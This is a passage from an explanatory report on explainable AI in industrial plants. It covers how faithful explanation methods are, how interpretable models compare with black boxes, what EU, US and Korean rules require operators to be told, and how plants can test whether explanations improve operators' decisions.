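| Rule-based model | The stated rule produced the output | Whether the rule is right and covers this case |
| Physics-based model | The prediction follows from known equations | Whether the equations still fit the equipment |
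| Knowledge graph | Engineers can inspect every link in the explanation | Whether the links are complete, and whether the system used them to decide |
| Changing an input | The output and explanation respond as they should in the cases tested | All other cases, and the effect in the real plant |

A link to the source helps most when it opens the exact passage and shows the manual's edition, or opens the sensor curve for the right period. If ordinary software copies the passage from the document, the language model can still choose the wrong passage but cannot invent one. The GE Vernova tool similarly divides the work between ordinary software and the language model.

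Even if a cited page supports the assistant's answer, the assistant may have answered from memory and found the page afterwards. Rastogi mentions one method that checks whether a cited passage supports a statement and another that traces which passages the model drew on. Knowing that the page supports the answer is enough for an operator who only wants the right torque, but an engineer needs to know what the assistant used to judge whether it will still give the right torque after the manual changes.

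Rules and equations tie the explanation more closely to how the decision is made, as in the nuclear-inspection rover described by Luckcuck and colleagues. A physics-based model of a distillation column can also estimate the effect of more reflux, which a score cannot. But the model may assume clean equipment, in which case its prediction will be wrong if deposits have built up on the trays.

Penn State's *Researchers building manufacturing AI that can explain reasoning to engineers*, published in November 2026, describes a project that combines neural networks with knowledge graphs of engineering rules. Its two case studies are rebalancing an assembly line with General Motors and inspecting welds at a Pennsylvania manufacturer. In the weld study, a neural network will look for cracks, porosity and other defects in images. If it finds porosity, the system will follow links in the graph to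 a likely cause, such as an electrode that travels too fast, and suggest an adjustment for the welder to check.

This design would give the welder something closer to a causal reason than a heatmap does, and engineers could correct a wrong link. But no rule explains why the neural network classified the image as showing porosity, so the welder would still have to look at the weld. Porosity can also have several causes, including dirty metal, and the system would need the recorded travel speed as well as the graph to identify the cause. The US Department of Energy funds the project, which has announced plans but no results so far.

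The last remedy is to change an input and see whether the output and the explanation change accordingly. Engineers could change the press vacuum from 45 kilopascals to its normal 60 in the recorded data behind the paper machine's web-break alarm. The predicted risk should fall, and the alarm should no longer give low vacuum as the reason. If the risk stays the same, the explanation was unfaithful, or another reading carries the same information.

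The test needs a control. Rastogi added the supposedly missing fact to a profile and asked the model to choose again. In one of three sets of tests, this changed the choice more than adding an irrelevant sentence did, but the other two sets did not confirm this result. Irrelevant sentences also changed some choices, particularly when added to the profile that the model had criticised. Engineers at the paper mill should therefore also change a reading that ought not to matter.

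Correlated sensors make the test harder, because changing one thermometer's reading but not its duplicate's gives the model a combination unlike any in its training data. Mayne and colleagues avoided this by comparing real cases that differed in only one or two respects, and a plant could use its own records in the same way. For language models, a single run of the test is weak evidence, because asking for an explanation may itself change the decision, as may seemingly unrelated changes to the prompt (*From Plausible to Actionable*, 2026).

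Engineers should test the explanation software too. During the work for *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026), a programming mistake reversed every explanation from one method. The researchers caught it and added a check that used a model whose output was known to rise with a particular input. With a mistake like that on the soldering line, the engineer would see an explanation that the oven was too hot when it was too cool.

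### Should plants use interpretable models instead?

The main argument for interpretable models is that operators or engineers can read the model itself, so they don't need a separate explanation that may misrepresent it. This argument is strongest where a wrong explanation could lead to a dangerous action. The usual objection is that simpler models are less accurate.

The evidence on accuracy is mixed, and most of the losses are small. Many of the comparisons use AUC, the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen positive case, such as a real fault, higher than a randomly chosen negative one.

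- In *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, the black box had an AUC of 0.917 and the interpretable model 0.900.
- In *An interpretable data-driven approach to optimizing clinical fall risk assessment* (2025), a hospital study, the figures were 0.94 and 0.91.
- *XNNTab* (2025), an interpretable neural network, matched the widely used black-box method XGBoost on two datasets and came slightly below it on three.
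- *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025) describes one study of 16 drug-research tasks with a limited loss, and another of public-policy problems with no direct trade-off.

Whether a small loss of accuracy matters depends on the plant. Suppose a black box catches 90 per cent of web breaks and an interpretable model catches 88 per cent, with the same number of false alarms. At ten breaks every four weeks, the interpretable model misses one more break every 20 weeks. A mill might accept that in return for alarms its engineers can fully check. The extra misses would be harder to accept if a missed fault could injure someone.

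Defenders of black boxes can also argue that post-hoc explanations are often good enough. *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* measures how well the explanations alone can reproduce the black box's predictions. Correlation between inputs was the only source of loss, and at the levels typical of tabular data it reduced R², the share of variation that a model accounts for, by just 1 to 2 per cent. The reduction could be larger in plants, which install duplicate sensors and link their processes tightly.

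Interpretability also helps less than it seems to. All three thermometer models are formulas that anyone can read, yet they differ on which thermometer matters, and none includes a cause. An engineer can therefore understand exactly how model 1 works without knowing whether to add steam.

For sensor data, it makes sense to train both an interpretable model and a black box and compare them on the plant's own records, including start-ups and maintenance periods. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) tested 16 interpretable methods on 216 datasets, and its results are a starting point for choosing one. The explainable boosting machine and symbolic regression did best at predicting quantities, which a model of Kappa or film thickness must do. The first mainly adds up a separate curve for each input, and the second searches for a formula. If either is about as accurate as the black box,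 the plant has little reason to choose the black box.

A readable formula would not help with photographs, because its inputs would be a million pixels. The Siemens system is a possible compromise. It produces both its score and its heatmap by comparing a board with faultless ones, so the heatmap is probably closer to the calculation behind the score than a heatmap added afterwards by a separate method.

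## What do laws and standards require operators to be told?

European law requires very little explanation for most of the AI that operators use. An employer has to support its staff in learning about AI, but doesn't have to show an inspector why the AI gave a circuit board a score of 62. Stricter rules for AI that protects people or could injure them take effect between January 2027 and August 2028. Even then, operators will have no general right to an explanation.

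The main law is the EU's AI Act of 2024. It gives duties to the provider, the company that supplies an AI system, and to the deployer, the company that uses it. The Act uses "operator" to mean such companies, not workers who run machines. Most of the duties apply only to systems that the Act classifies as high-risk.

### When is industrial AI high-risk?

The European Commission's text of *Article 6* sets two conditions for an AI system to be high-risk because of its role in a product. First, the system must be a safety component of a product, or itself a product, covered by certain EU safety laws, such as those on machinery, pressure equipment and equipment for explosive atmospheres. Second, the product must require a third-party conformity assessment, in which an outside body checks it before sale.

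A safety component is meant to prevent harm, or would endanger people or property if it failed. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) give examples of both. A camera system that stops a robot when someone enters its cell is meant to prevent harm. An AI meant to save fuel in a gas appliance also counts if a malfunction could produce carbon monoxide. Predictive maintenance may or may not count, depending on whether a missed repair could hurt someone.

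In July 2026 the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, narrowed the definition. The definition now excludes AI that plants use only for non-safety aspects of quality control, user assistance, performance optimisation or automation, unless a failure would endanger health and safety. The exclusion covers most inspection aids and probably the pulp mill's Kappa forecast.

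Under the draft guidelines, the condition about outside assessment covers even products whose manufacturers may skip the outside body if they follow official standards. In *European Commission publishes draft AI Act guidelines on high-risk classification* (2026), the law firm Osborne Clarke says it thinks this covers more systems than businesses may have assumed. The Commission wrote the draft before the July amendment and invited comments until 23 July, so the final version may differ.

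A system can also be high-risk because its use is listed in Annex III of the Act. One entry covers safety components in road traffic, critical digital infrastructure and the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity, according to the European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure*. Paper mills and chemical plants are not on the list. The GE Vernova tool is used in power supply, but it would probably not qualify as high-risk because it only describes control logic and can't change anything.

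Another entry covers AI that evaluates workers' performance or assigns tasks according to their behaviour. Inspection software could therefore become high-risk if a plant used it to rate its inspectors.

### What applies in December 2026?

None of the high-risk duties apply yet. The Digital Omnibus postponed them because the technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

| Rule | Start date |
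|---|---|
| Support for employees' AI literacy | 2 February 2025, in a milder form since 27 July 2026 |
| Machinery Regulation | 20 January 2027 |
| Duties for high-risk uses in Annex III | 2 December 2027 |
| Duties for high-risk AI in regulated products | 2 August 2028 |
| Additional AI requirements for machinery | By 2 August 2028 |

A high-risk system already on the market when the Act's duties start is exempt from them until its design changes significantly, so some plants may use older, exempt systems for years.

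The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, reports that only one of the Act's standards, on quality management, had appeared by then. The missing standards matter because a provider that follows them can presume that it complies with the Act.

### What providers and employers must do

*Article 13* requires a high-risk system to be transparent enough for the deployer to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The instructions must state the system's purpose, its tested accuracy and the known circumstances that could reduce that accuracy. Engineers at Infineon asked for similar validity limits. If a film-thickness model were high-risk, its provider would have to disclose any temperature above which its accuracy is known to fall.

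The article sets weaker requirements for explaining individual outputs. "Where applicable", the instructions must describe the system's ability to provide information that helps explain its output. The article doesn't name any explanation method, such as heatmaps or feature importance. It also addresses the company, so operators in the control room might not receive the information unless another rule requires it.

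*Article 14* is that rule. It covers the people who oversee a high-risk system, and requires the provider to enable them to:

- understand what the system can and can't do
- notice when it behaves unexpectedly
- interpret its output correctly
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely on its output too much
- ignore, override or reverse the output, or stop the system safely.

These measures must suit the system's risks, autonomy and context of use. That fits the idea that a system that acts alone should explain different things from one that gives advice, but the article doesn't specify what each should explain.

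Awareness of automation bias is also a modest goal. Participants in the experiments on AI advice often followed wrong recommendations even when they knew the AI made mistakes, so a warning in a training course might satisfy the Act's wording without changing what operators do. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) examines how unevenly the Act divides responsibility between providers and deployers for reducing this bias. The Act's article on human oversight has no matching provision on disregarding correct advice, which was the more harmful error at Siemens.

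*Article 26* requires the employer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, and to keep the system's logs for at least six months. If the employer has reason to think the system presents a risk, it must suspend use and inform the provider and the authorities. Before using a high-risk system at work, the employer must also tell the affected workers and their representatives that they will be subject to it. The article doesn't require the employer to explain how the system works.

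For AI that isn't high-risk, operators benefit mainly from the literacy rule, which requires companies to take measures to support their staff's AI literacy, taking account of people's experience and the context of use. Since July 2026 the rule has stated that companies need not guarantee any particular level. A short lesson on why an input's high importance score doesn't prove that it caused the result would be a sensible way to follow the rule.

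### Is there a right to an explanation?

Article 86 of the AI Act gives a much narrower right to an explanation than the universal one people sometimes describe. It applies when a deployer makes a decision on the basis of a high-risk system listed in Annex III, and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on a person who considers them harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. That person can ask what role the AI played and what the main elements of the decision were.

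An inspector has no such right to know why a board scored 62, because the decision is about the board. The same inspector might have one if the plant withheld a bonus based on an AI's rating of their work. The *Enlightenment 4.0 Business manual* (2025), an Austrian guide to the article from the Research Institute - Digital Human Rights Center, gives credit scoring and insurance as examples of decisions that may involve AI.

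The article also excludes critical infrastructure, as the Austrian regulator RTR confirms in *Deployer obligations*. Neither a grid operator nor a customer who loses power can therefore use it to demand an explanation of decisions made by an AI that protects the power supply. The article also excludes safety components of machinery, because they are classed as high-risk under product law, not Annex III.

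Article 86 has formally applied since 2 August 2026. But it depends on a classification that doesn't take effect until December 2027, so probably no one can use it before then.

### Machinery that acts by itself

The European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), comes closest of any law to requiring explanations for operators. Where relevant, machines with "self-evolving" behaviour that work with some autonomy must communicate to operators, in a way they can understand, what they are going to do and why. This covers actions and reasoning in the SAT model, but not the projected outcome.

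The machine must also stay within its defined task and movement space, and people must be able to correct it at any time to keep it safe. The regulation requires its safety software to record data about safety-related decisions, and this data must be kept for one year. The record is for the authorities, so operators don't necessarily see it.

Autonomous mobile machines, such as driverless forklifts, must have a function that lets a supervisor monitor them remotely. The function must alert the supervisor to current or approaching dangers that require intervention. If the function isn't active, the machine must not run.

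The regulation doesn't define "self-evolving", so it is debatable whether the term covers models that stop learning before delivery, as many industrial models do.

The AI Act would originally have applied to machinery as well. The Digital Omnibus removed most of that overlap, so Articles 13, 14 and 26 no longer cover AI in machinery directly. The Commission must instead add matching design requirements to the Machinery Regulation. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) says the aim is to reorganise the obligations without eliminating them, but that the effect depends on what the Commission writes.

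The provisions to be carried over include Articles 13 and 14 but not Article 26. Unless the Commission goes further, an employer with an AI-controlled press will have no duty under either law to tell workers about the AI in advance. Read literally, the amended Act also doesn't apply its literacy rule to high-risk machinery. The Act still covers pressure equipment, so all of these articles could apply to an AI that shuts down a reactor to prevent runaway pressure.

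EU rules on work equipment already require employers to inform and train the people who use machines. The EU AI Act also allows national laws and collective agreements that are more favourable to workers (Osborne Clarke, *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). A works council could therefore negotiate a right to explanations that the Act doesn't provide.

### What standards add

IEEE 7001, a voluntary standard for autonomous systems, defines levels of transparency that a buyer can specify and test. For users, the lower levels roughly require a manual with examples, then interactive training. Higher levels require the system to provide explanations of why it has just done something and what it would do in another situation. At the highest level, the system provides explanations continuously and adapts them to the user.

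The third nuclear experiment suggests that a higher level is not always better for the operator. The standard has separate scales for other groups, including accident investigators, so a plant could ask for a detailed record for investigators and a much simpler display for operators on shift.

ISO/IEC TS 6254 describes explanation methods and the purposes they can serve for different people, while ISO/IEC 12792 provides a common vocabulary for information about AI systems. They help a buyer write a clear specification, but neither sets a minimum level of detail for the information on an operator's screen.

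Control-room standards are older and more concrete. ISO 11064 covers the ergonomics of control centres and bases their design on the tasks people do there. Under the alarm standards IEC 62682 and ISA 18.2, an alarm has to call for a timely response. Engineers who review a proposed alarm normally document its likely cause, the consequence of ignoring it, the right response and the time available. Together, these items are a short explanation written by people who know the process. A plant could require the same four items for every AI warning, and keep warnings that need no response out of the alarm list.

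### The United States and South Korea

The United States has no federal equivalent of the AI Act, and its workplace-safety rules generally apply whether or not a machine uses AI. The federal rule on hazardous chemical processes requires employers to document operating limits, the consequences of exceeding them and the steps to correct a deviation, and to train operators in these procedures. If a distillation column held enough benzene and toluene to fall under the rule, the employer would have to teach operators what happens outside the limits but would not have to explain why an AI recommended more steam. The government's AI Risk Management Framework lists explainability among the qualities of trustworthy AI, but it is voluntary.

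South Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect in January 2026, is more explicit. Companies that supply "high-impact" AI must plan how to explain its results, the main criteria behind them and the data used in training, as far as technically possible. The law's list of high-impact areas includes energy and nuclear facilities but not ordinary manufacturing, so an inspector on an electronics line would gain little from it.

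### A defect-detection aid

A circuit-board inspection system like the one at Siemens isn't a safety component under the EU AI Act if it checks only quality. A plant in the EU that buys one has to support its inspectors' AI literacy, but the Act doesn't require a heatmap, an accuracy figure or an override button, even though the heatmap made Siemens workers much more accurate.

The classification is less clear if the boards control car brakes, because a missed defect could injure someone and the exclusion covers only quality control unrelated to safety. However, the draft guidelines treat a safety component as part of the regulated product, and the inspection system stays in the factory. The system is probably not high-risk, but the plant should get legal advice.

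How the plant uses the records matters more. If managers start rating inspectors by how often they overrule the AI, the system may fall under the employment entry in Annex III. The plant could then legally become the provider, with much heavier duties, because it has changed the system's purpose.

### An AI that can stop or start a press

Metalworking presses that people load by hand are on the Machinery Regulation's list of higher-risk machines. The draft guidelines treat the AI in such a machine as high-risk if it is a safety component, which depends on what it does:

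| The AI's task | Is it a safety component? |
|---|---|
| Stop the press when a hand is near the die | Yes, because its purpose is to prevent injury |
| Start the press when the metal sheet is in place | Yes, if a wrong start could injure someone |
| Stop the press when parts come out cracked | Probably not, if a failure would only produce scrap |

An independent light curtain that blocks the press whenever a hand is inside might change the answer for an AI that starts the press, because a mistake by the AI alone could no longer hurt anyone. The design of the whole machine therefore affects what its maker has to explain.

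The duty to communicate planned actions applies to new presses with self-evolving behaviour from 20 January 2027. Before a stroke, the display might read, "Starting in 3 seconds: sheet in place, guard closed." An explanation must not delay an emergency stop, so the display should give the reason afterwards, for example, "Stopped: hand detected left of the die. Clear the area, then restart by hand."

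By August 2028, the maker should also have to meet requirements that reflect Articles 13 and 14. The operator might then learn, for example, that the camera is less reliable with dark gloves. The Commission has not yet decided how such information must reach the operator.

### How much, and how fast?

The AI Act does not quantify how detailed an explanation must be or how long it may take to read. It uses terms such as "sufficiently transparent" and "appropriate and proportionate", and requires instructions to be concise and complete. A one-line reason or a full dashboard could satisfy Article 13 if deployers can interpret the output.

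Article 14 also contains nothing about how long people have to interpret the system's output. A provider could test a display with one alarm in a quiet room, and the plant could then give it to an operator who faces 15 alarms in ten minutes. The employer's duty to provide "necessary support" might include enough time to read, but this isn't explicit in the text.

The Machinery Regulation covers workload in more detail. Designers must keep fatigue and psychological stress to a minimum, which includes avoiding both a work rate set by the machine and monitoring that requires long concentration. These requirements are a reason not to make a press operator read a constant stream of messages, but they set no limit on messages per hour. A plant that wants a numerical limit still has to use the alarm guidance or time its own operators.

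## How can a plant test whether its explanations work?

A plant can learn the most by having operators use the same AI with and without its explanations, on recorded cases whose outcomes are already known. The AI's advice should be wrong in many of these cases, because a good AI makes too few mistakes in normal operation to show whether explanations help people catch them. If the explanations pass this test, the plant can run the AI alongside existing practice, release it to one crew at a time and keep checking. There is little research to guide this continued checking, because hardly any studies have followed operators using AI explanations for months.

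Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation*, compare checklists with experiments as ways to verify the human oversight that the EU AI Act requires. A checklist would be cheaper, and an auditor can quickly confirm that a stop button exists, but not that an operator would notice a wrong recommendation. Testing that takes a study with real users and someone who knows how to run one, so Langer and colleagues suggest using studies where a checklist leaves doubt.

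### Five stages

| Stage | Comparison | Measures | Reason to stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known faults | The explanation against the confirmed cause and a crude rule | How often it points to the right place | The crude rule does as well |
| Recorded cases | The same AI with and without the explanation | Correct advice accepted, wrong advice refused, time taken | The added mistakes cost more than the prevented ones |
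| Parallel running | The AI's hidden advice against current practice | Error rate, warnings per shift | The AI does worse than current practice |
| Staged release | Crews with the explanation against crews with only the AI's output | As for recorded cases, plus missed alarms | An explanation contributes to a serious mistake |
| Monitoring | Each month against earlier months | Overrides, their outcomes, explanations opened | Results fall below a limit set before release |

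The plant should write down its limits before each stage, while nobody has a result to defend. PIC/S's *Annex 22*, a draft rule for AI in medicine manufacturing from an international group of inspectorates, would require companies to have an approved test plan with acceptance criteria and to justify any departure from it. They would also have to record which features contributed to the AI's decisions during testing, and review them before approving the results. The European Medicines Agency (EMA, 2026) expects publication in early 2027. Other industries don't have to follow the rule, but could use the same procedure.

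To test explanations on the known faults, suppose the paper mill has 60 past web breaks with a confirmed cause (the figures are invented). The explanations point to the right part of the machine in 48 of them. Engineers also try a crude rule that picks the sensor furthest from its normal value, and it is right in 46, so the explanations add almost nothing to an ordinary trend display.

This check should also include false alarms. The EXPLAIN Project recommends evaluating the model and its explanations separately. An explanation can still be useful when the model is wrong, so engineers should ask whether a false alarm's message contains anything that would expose the mistake, such as a normal moisture reading.

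### The same AI, with and without the explanation

Comparing an explained AI with no AI mixes the effect of the explanation with the effect of the advice. In the online experiment by Senoner and colleagues, balanced accuracy was 15 points higher with the heatmap than with no AI, but the score alone accounted for nine of those points.

The two displays must match in everything else, including any recommended repair.

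Each operator can try both displays on different but equally hard cases, with half the operators starting on each display. This takes fewer people than using two separate groups. But an operator who has learned from the explanations that the AI ignores maintenance work will still know this when using the display without them, so the difference between the displays may look smaller than it is. A plant with enough operators can avoid this problem by using separate groups.

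The software need not be expensive. *WebXAII* (2025) describes an open-source tool for running such experiments in a web browser. Its developers used it to recreate the protocol of the maze experiments on over-reliance, including the training phase, separate groups and questionnaires.

### Four results that can disagree

| Result | How to measure it | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction | Ratings of clarity, detail and usefulness | People can be satisfied with an empty explanation |
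| Understanding | Predictions of what the AI will do | An expert may predict the process and ignore the explanation |
| Trust | A questionnaire | It can rise for a system that is often wrong |
| Decision quality | Right and wrong advice accepted, and the cost of the mistakes | It doesn't show why people decided as they did |

A single questionnaire can fail to distinguish operators who understand the software from those who only feel that they do. The EXPLAIN guidebook reprints a nine-item satisfaction scale that includes the statement "The explanation helped me understand why" the software did what it did. Someone who agrees feels that they understand, but may still be unable to predict the software's next output.

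Measuring the four separately also helps engineers decide what to change. If understanding improves but decisions don't, the explanation probably covers something operators don't need for the decision. If decisions improve without understanding, the explanation may be directing attention, as when a heatmap sends an inspector to the right joint. That may be enough for inspection, but it is a weak basis for supervising an AI that acts alone.

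### Can operators predict what the system will do?

Forward simulatability is how well people can predict a system's output from its inputs and explanation. When Brorsson and colleagues hid the forecasts at the mine and the mill, most operators relied on their usual sensors, so a correct prediction may reflect only their knowledge of the process.

Hase and Bansal's *Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020) tests whether explanations help people predict a model's output. It compares people who have explanations with people who see the same examples without them. It also balances cases the model got right with cases it got wrong, so participants can't do well just by working out the true answer. They have to make a prediction for every case, so an explanation can't score well by helping with only a few.

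Comparing results with and without explanations can show that the explanations add little. In *Explained anomaly detection in text reviews* (2023), people studied 20 reviews with the model's verdicts, then predicted its verdicts on ten new ones, first without explanations and then with them. Their first predictions were already fairly accurate, and the explanations brought no general benefit. The explanations would have looked successful if the researchers had measured only the second round.

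An explanation can also reveal the answer. The feature-importance scores for the faulty circuit board add 65 percentage points to an average risk of 5 per cent, so an inspector could calculate the hidden prediction of 70 per cent without understanding anything about solder.

Counterfactual simulation, which *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) distinguishes from forward simulation, is a harder test. People see the input, output and explanation, then predict what the model would do if the input changed. For the web-break alarm, operators might be asked whether it would still go off if the press vacuum were 55 kilopascals instead of 45. Operators could also predict whether the AI will be right, which is closer to the judgement they have to make on shift.

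Operators' time is scarce, so a plant might rule out clearly poor explanations before involving operators. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior* (2026) ran its prediction tests with language models as well as people. A plant could also use language models for a first round of tests, but they can't show how a tired operator would interpret the screen.

### Why rare errors need so many cases

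Suppose a plant wants to know how often operators accept wrong advice. It expects a rate near 20 per cent and wants to be within 5 percentage points of the true figure, with 95 per cent confidence. The number of wrong recommendations it needs is

n = 1.96² × p × (1 − p) ÷ d²

where p is the expected rate and d the margin. With p = 0.20 and d = 0.05, n is 246.

If the AI is wrong 2.5 per cent of the time, a plant would need about 9,800 ordinary cases to collect 246 wrong recommendations (246 ÷ 0.025). The furnace AI, which makes 24 recommendations a shift, would take 410 shifts to produce that many cases, or four and a half months of round-the-clock work.

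Even this is too optimistic, because the formula treats every judgement as independent. One operator may check everything and another almost nothing, so 20 judgements from one person contain less information than one each from 20 people. The usual correction multiplies the sample by

1 + (m − 1) × ICC

where m is the number of wrong recommendations each person judges and ICC is the share of the variation that comes from differences between people. With 20 judgements each and an ICC of 0.1, the multiplier is 2.9. The plant then needs about 710 judgements of wrong advice from 36 operators, which means more than 28,000 ordinary cases.

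Comparing two displays can require even more wrong recommendations. A plant needs about 200 for each display to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall in over-reliance from 20 to 10 per cent, and about 900 for each to have the same chance of detecting a fall from 20 to 15 per cent. Both figures assume that separate groups of operators use the two displays, and neither is corrected for repeated judgements by the same operator.

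Showing the same few mistakes to more people doesn't solve the problem. The 48 Siemens workers made 240 judgements of wrong predictions, almost the number in the first calculation, but all on the same five boards.

### Planting errors in recorded cases

A plant can avoid waiting for wrong advice to occur by choosing recorded cases so that, say, 20 out of 100 contain it. If 36 operators each judge all 100 cases in one session, the plant gets 720 judgements of wrong advice. At a minute per case, each session takes less than two hours.

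The best source of test errors is the AI's own past mistakes, because they come with the explanations it produced. If there are too few, engineers can alter an input and let the AI produce a new error, since one that a person makes up may be far easier or harder to spot than a real one. For example, they might change the press vacuum in an old record from 60 to 45 kilopascals, to imitate a broken gauge, and let the system generate a false alarm and its explanation. The test errors should also have different causes, such as faulty sensors and unfamiliar paper grades, and different operators should see different examples.

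Adding wrong advice to a test distorts the overall accuracy figure, so the plant has to recalculate the results for its normal error rate. Suppose half the test cases contain wrong advice. With the explanation, operators accept 95 per cent of the correct advice instead of 90, but also 30 per cent of the wrong advice instead of 20. They decide correctly in 82.5 per cent of test cases with the explanation and 85 per cent without it, so the explanation looks harmful. But if they accepted advice at the same rates in a plant where 2.5 per cent of it is wrong, they would decide correctly in 94.4 per cent of cases with the explanation and 89.8 per cent without it. Whether the explanation is worth having still depends on how serious each kind of mistake is.

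A test with more errors than normal operation is likely to underestimate over-reliance, because people miss more of what they rarely see. *Can Radiologists Learn From Airport Baggage Screening* cites research in which people found only 70 per cent of the targets in a simple visual search when 1 per cent of the images contained one. Similarly, an operator will probably check more carefully when one recommendation in five is wrong than when one in forty is. The plant could estimate the size of this effect by giving a few operators a much longer series with few errors.

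Airports have the most experience with planted cases. Their X-ray systems insert images of weapons and bombs into the X-rays of passengers' bags and record whether the screener notices. In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed 1.2 million such events from 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. Screeners who found more of the inserted items also found more of the real items testers tried to smuggle through, so the planted cases were a useful indicator of how well screeners detect real items.

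The projected items were also easier to detect than the smuggled ones, and screeners found a larger share of them. In an earlier study, about a third of such images looked unrealistic to screeners. The detection rate for projected items rose over the four years, but it is impossible to tell from the data whether screeners had become more skilled or had come to recognise the images. A plant should therefore replace its planted cases regularly, starting with those that everyone gets right.

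The screeners knew about the programme, and the system told them at once when they had found a projected item. A plant should be as open with its operators. It can tell them that some recorded advice is wrong without saying which, and should show them the answers afterwards. Operators who discovered a secret test might treat the next real warning as another test. Wrong control advice should never appear on a live screen, even if operators know about the testing, because someone may act on it before anyone can explain that it is a test.

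### Parallel running and staged release

Running the AI in parallel with the existing process, as an engineer at Infineon wanted, tests it under current conditions. If operators don't see its output, engineers can compare its advice with decisions it didn't influence. The PIC/S draft says a model should perform at least as well as the process it replaces. A plant that doesn't know how many defects its inspectors miss has to find out before it can make this comparison.

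Operators don't see the explanations at this stage, so engineers can't yet learn how operators will respond to them. Engineers can still examine the explanation wherever the AI and the operator disagreed. The outcome won't always show who was right, since an operator who slowed the paper machine may have prevented a break.

When it releases the system, a mill with four crews could give all of them the AI's alarms, then add the explanations for one crew every four weeks, in random order. The mill can then compare each crew's results before and after it gets the explanations, and use results from the crews still waiting to check whether something else has changed, such as the wood supply.

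The mill has only about ten web breaks every four weeks, so it can't expect to prove that explanations prevent them. It can still find problems that don't show up in recorded cases, such as an explanation that covers another alarm or arrives after the operator has acted. Either problem would be a good reason to pause before introducing explanations to the next crew.

### What to log after release

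| Record | What it can reveal |
|---|---|
| Each override, with a short reason | Where operators and the AI disagree |
| Whether the override was right | Disregard of good advice, or a weakness in the AI |
| Whether the operator opened the explanation | Whether anyone uses it, and for which cases |
| Time from message to decision | Slower work, or approval without checking |
| Model version, product and maintenance work | What else changed at the same time |

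The override log misses over-reliance, because an operator who accepts wrong advice overrides nothing. The plant therefore has to check some accepted advice as well, for example with an electrical test on a random sample of approved boards. If 2.5 per cent of the advice is wrong and operators accept a fifth of the wrong advice, 1,000 random checks will find about five such mistakes. That is enough to notice a serious failure but too few to track a trend, so the plant should also repeat the recorded test every few months with new errors.

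The two sources are most useful together. For example, operators might open 60 per cent of the explanations in the first month and 10 per cent in the sixth. If they still reject as much wrong advice when the test is repeated, they have probably learned what the explanations contain. If they reject much less, they have stopped checking, and the plant needs to change the display or the training.

The PIC/S draft would have companies monitor whether incoming data still resembles the data used to test the model. If a company tested the model less thoroughly because an operator makes the final decision, it would also have to monitor the operator's performance, as with any manual task. After any change to the model, the system or the process, the company would have to decide whether to retest. A new camera lamp could prompt this decision, since it may change the heatmaps as well as the scores.

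Long-term field studies that could guide this work are very rare. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice* (2025) followed a development team for 18 months, until three clinicians tested the team's image-recognition system with nine infants. It examined how the team worked out what the system had to explain, not whether explanations keep improving decisions. Kernan Freire and colleagues ran factory trials for two years but collected opinions. Raees and Papangelis find that there has been little experimental work on how reliance develops over time. No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have compared the same industrial AI with and without explanations over months of production.

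### Privacy and the operators' part in the test

A log used to test whether explanations work also records which operators were slow, didn't open the explanations or made mistakes. Operators who expect to be punished may open every explanation without reading it, or stop overriding the AI, and then the log no longer reflects normal work.

Radiologists surveyed for the baggage-screening article had similar worries about planting fictional patients among real ones. A tenth of those invited answered, 153 in all. Of these, 44 per cent thought it was a bad idea and 31 per cent a good one. Two-thirds saw fear of disciplinary action as an obstacle, and 58 per cent thought radiologists would feel upset or patronised. Almost all wanted the radiologist to receive the results, but only 57 per cent wanted a supervisor in the department to see them.

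The test is also too imprecise for judging individual operators. With 20 planted errors each, a plant can compare two displays but can't fairly rank the crew. An operator who accepts four of the 20 has a measured rate of 20 per cent, but the true rate could be anywhere from about 8 to 42 per cent. At the airport, Buser and colleagues found that screeners needed an average of 125 projected items for a score reliable enough to compare groups, and 214 to reach the minimum they recommend when a score has consequences for the person.

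The plant can report results by display and by type of case, keep names separate from the data and delete the link between them after a fixed period. Operators or their representatives should agree in advance who may see which results, and that nobody will use them to decide discipline or pay. Using the results to rate workers could also bring the system under the AI Act's high-risk rules.

Operators should also help design the test. They can say which recorded cases look artificial, what a competent colleague would have done with the information available at the time, and which mistakes would do serious harm. An engineer might count an unnecessary slowdown of the paper machine as a minor error, while the crew knows that on one grade of paper it ruins the whole reel. Treating the slowdown as a serious error could reverse the choice between two displays.
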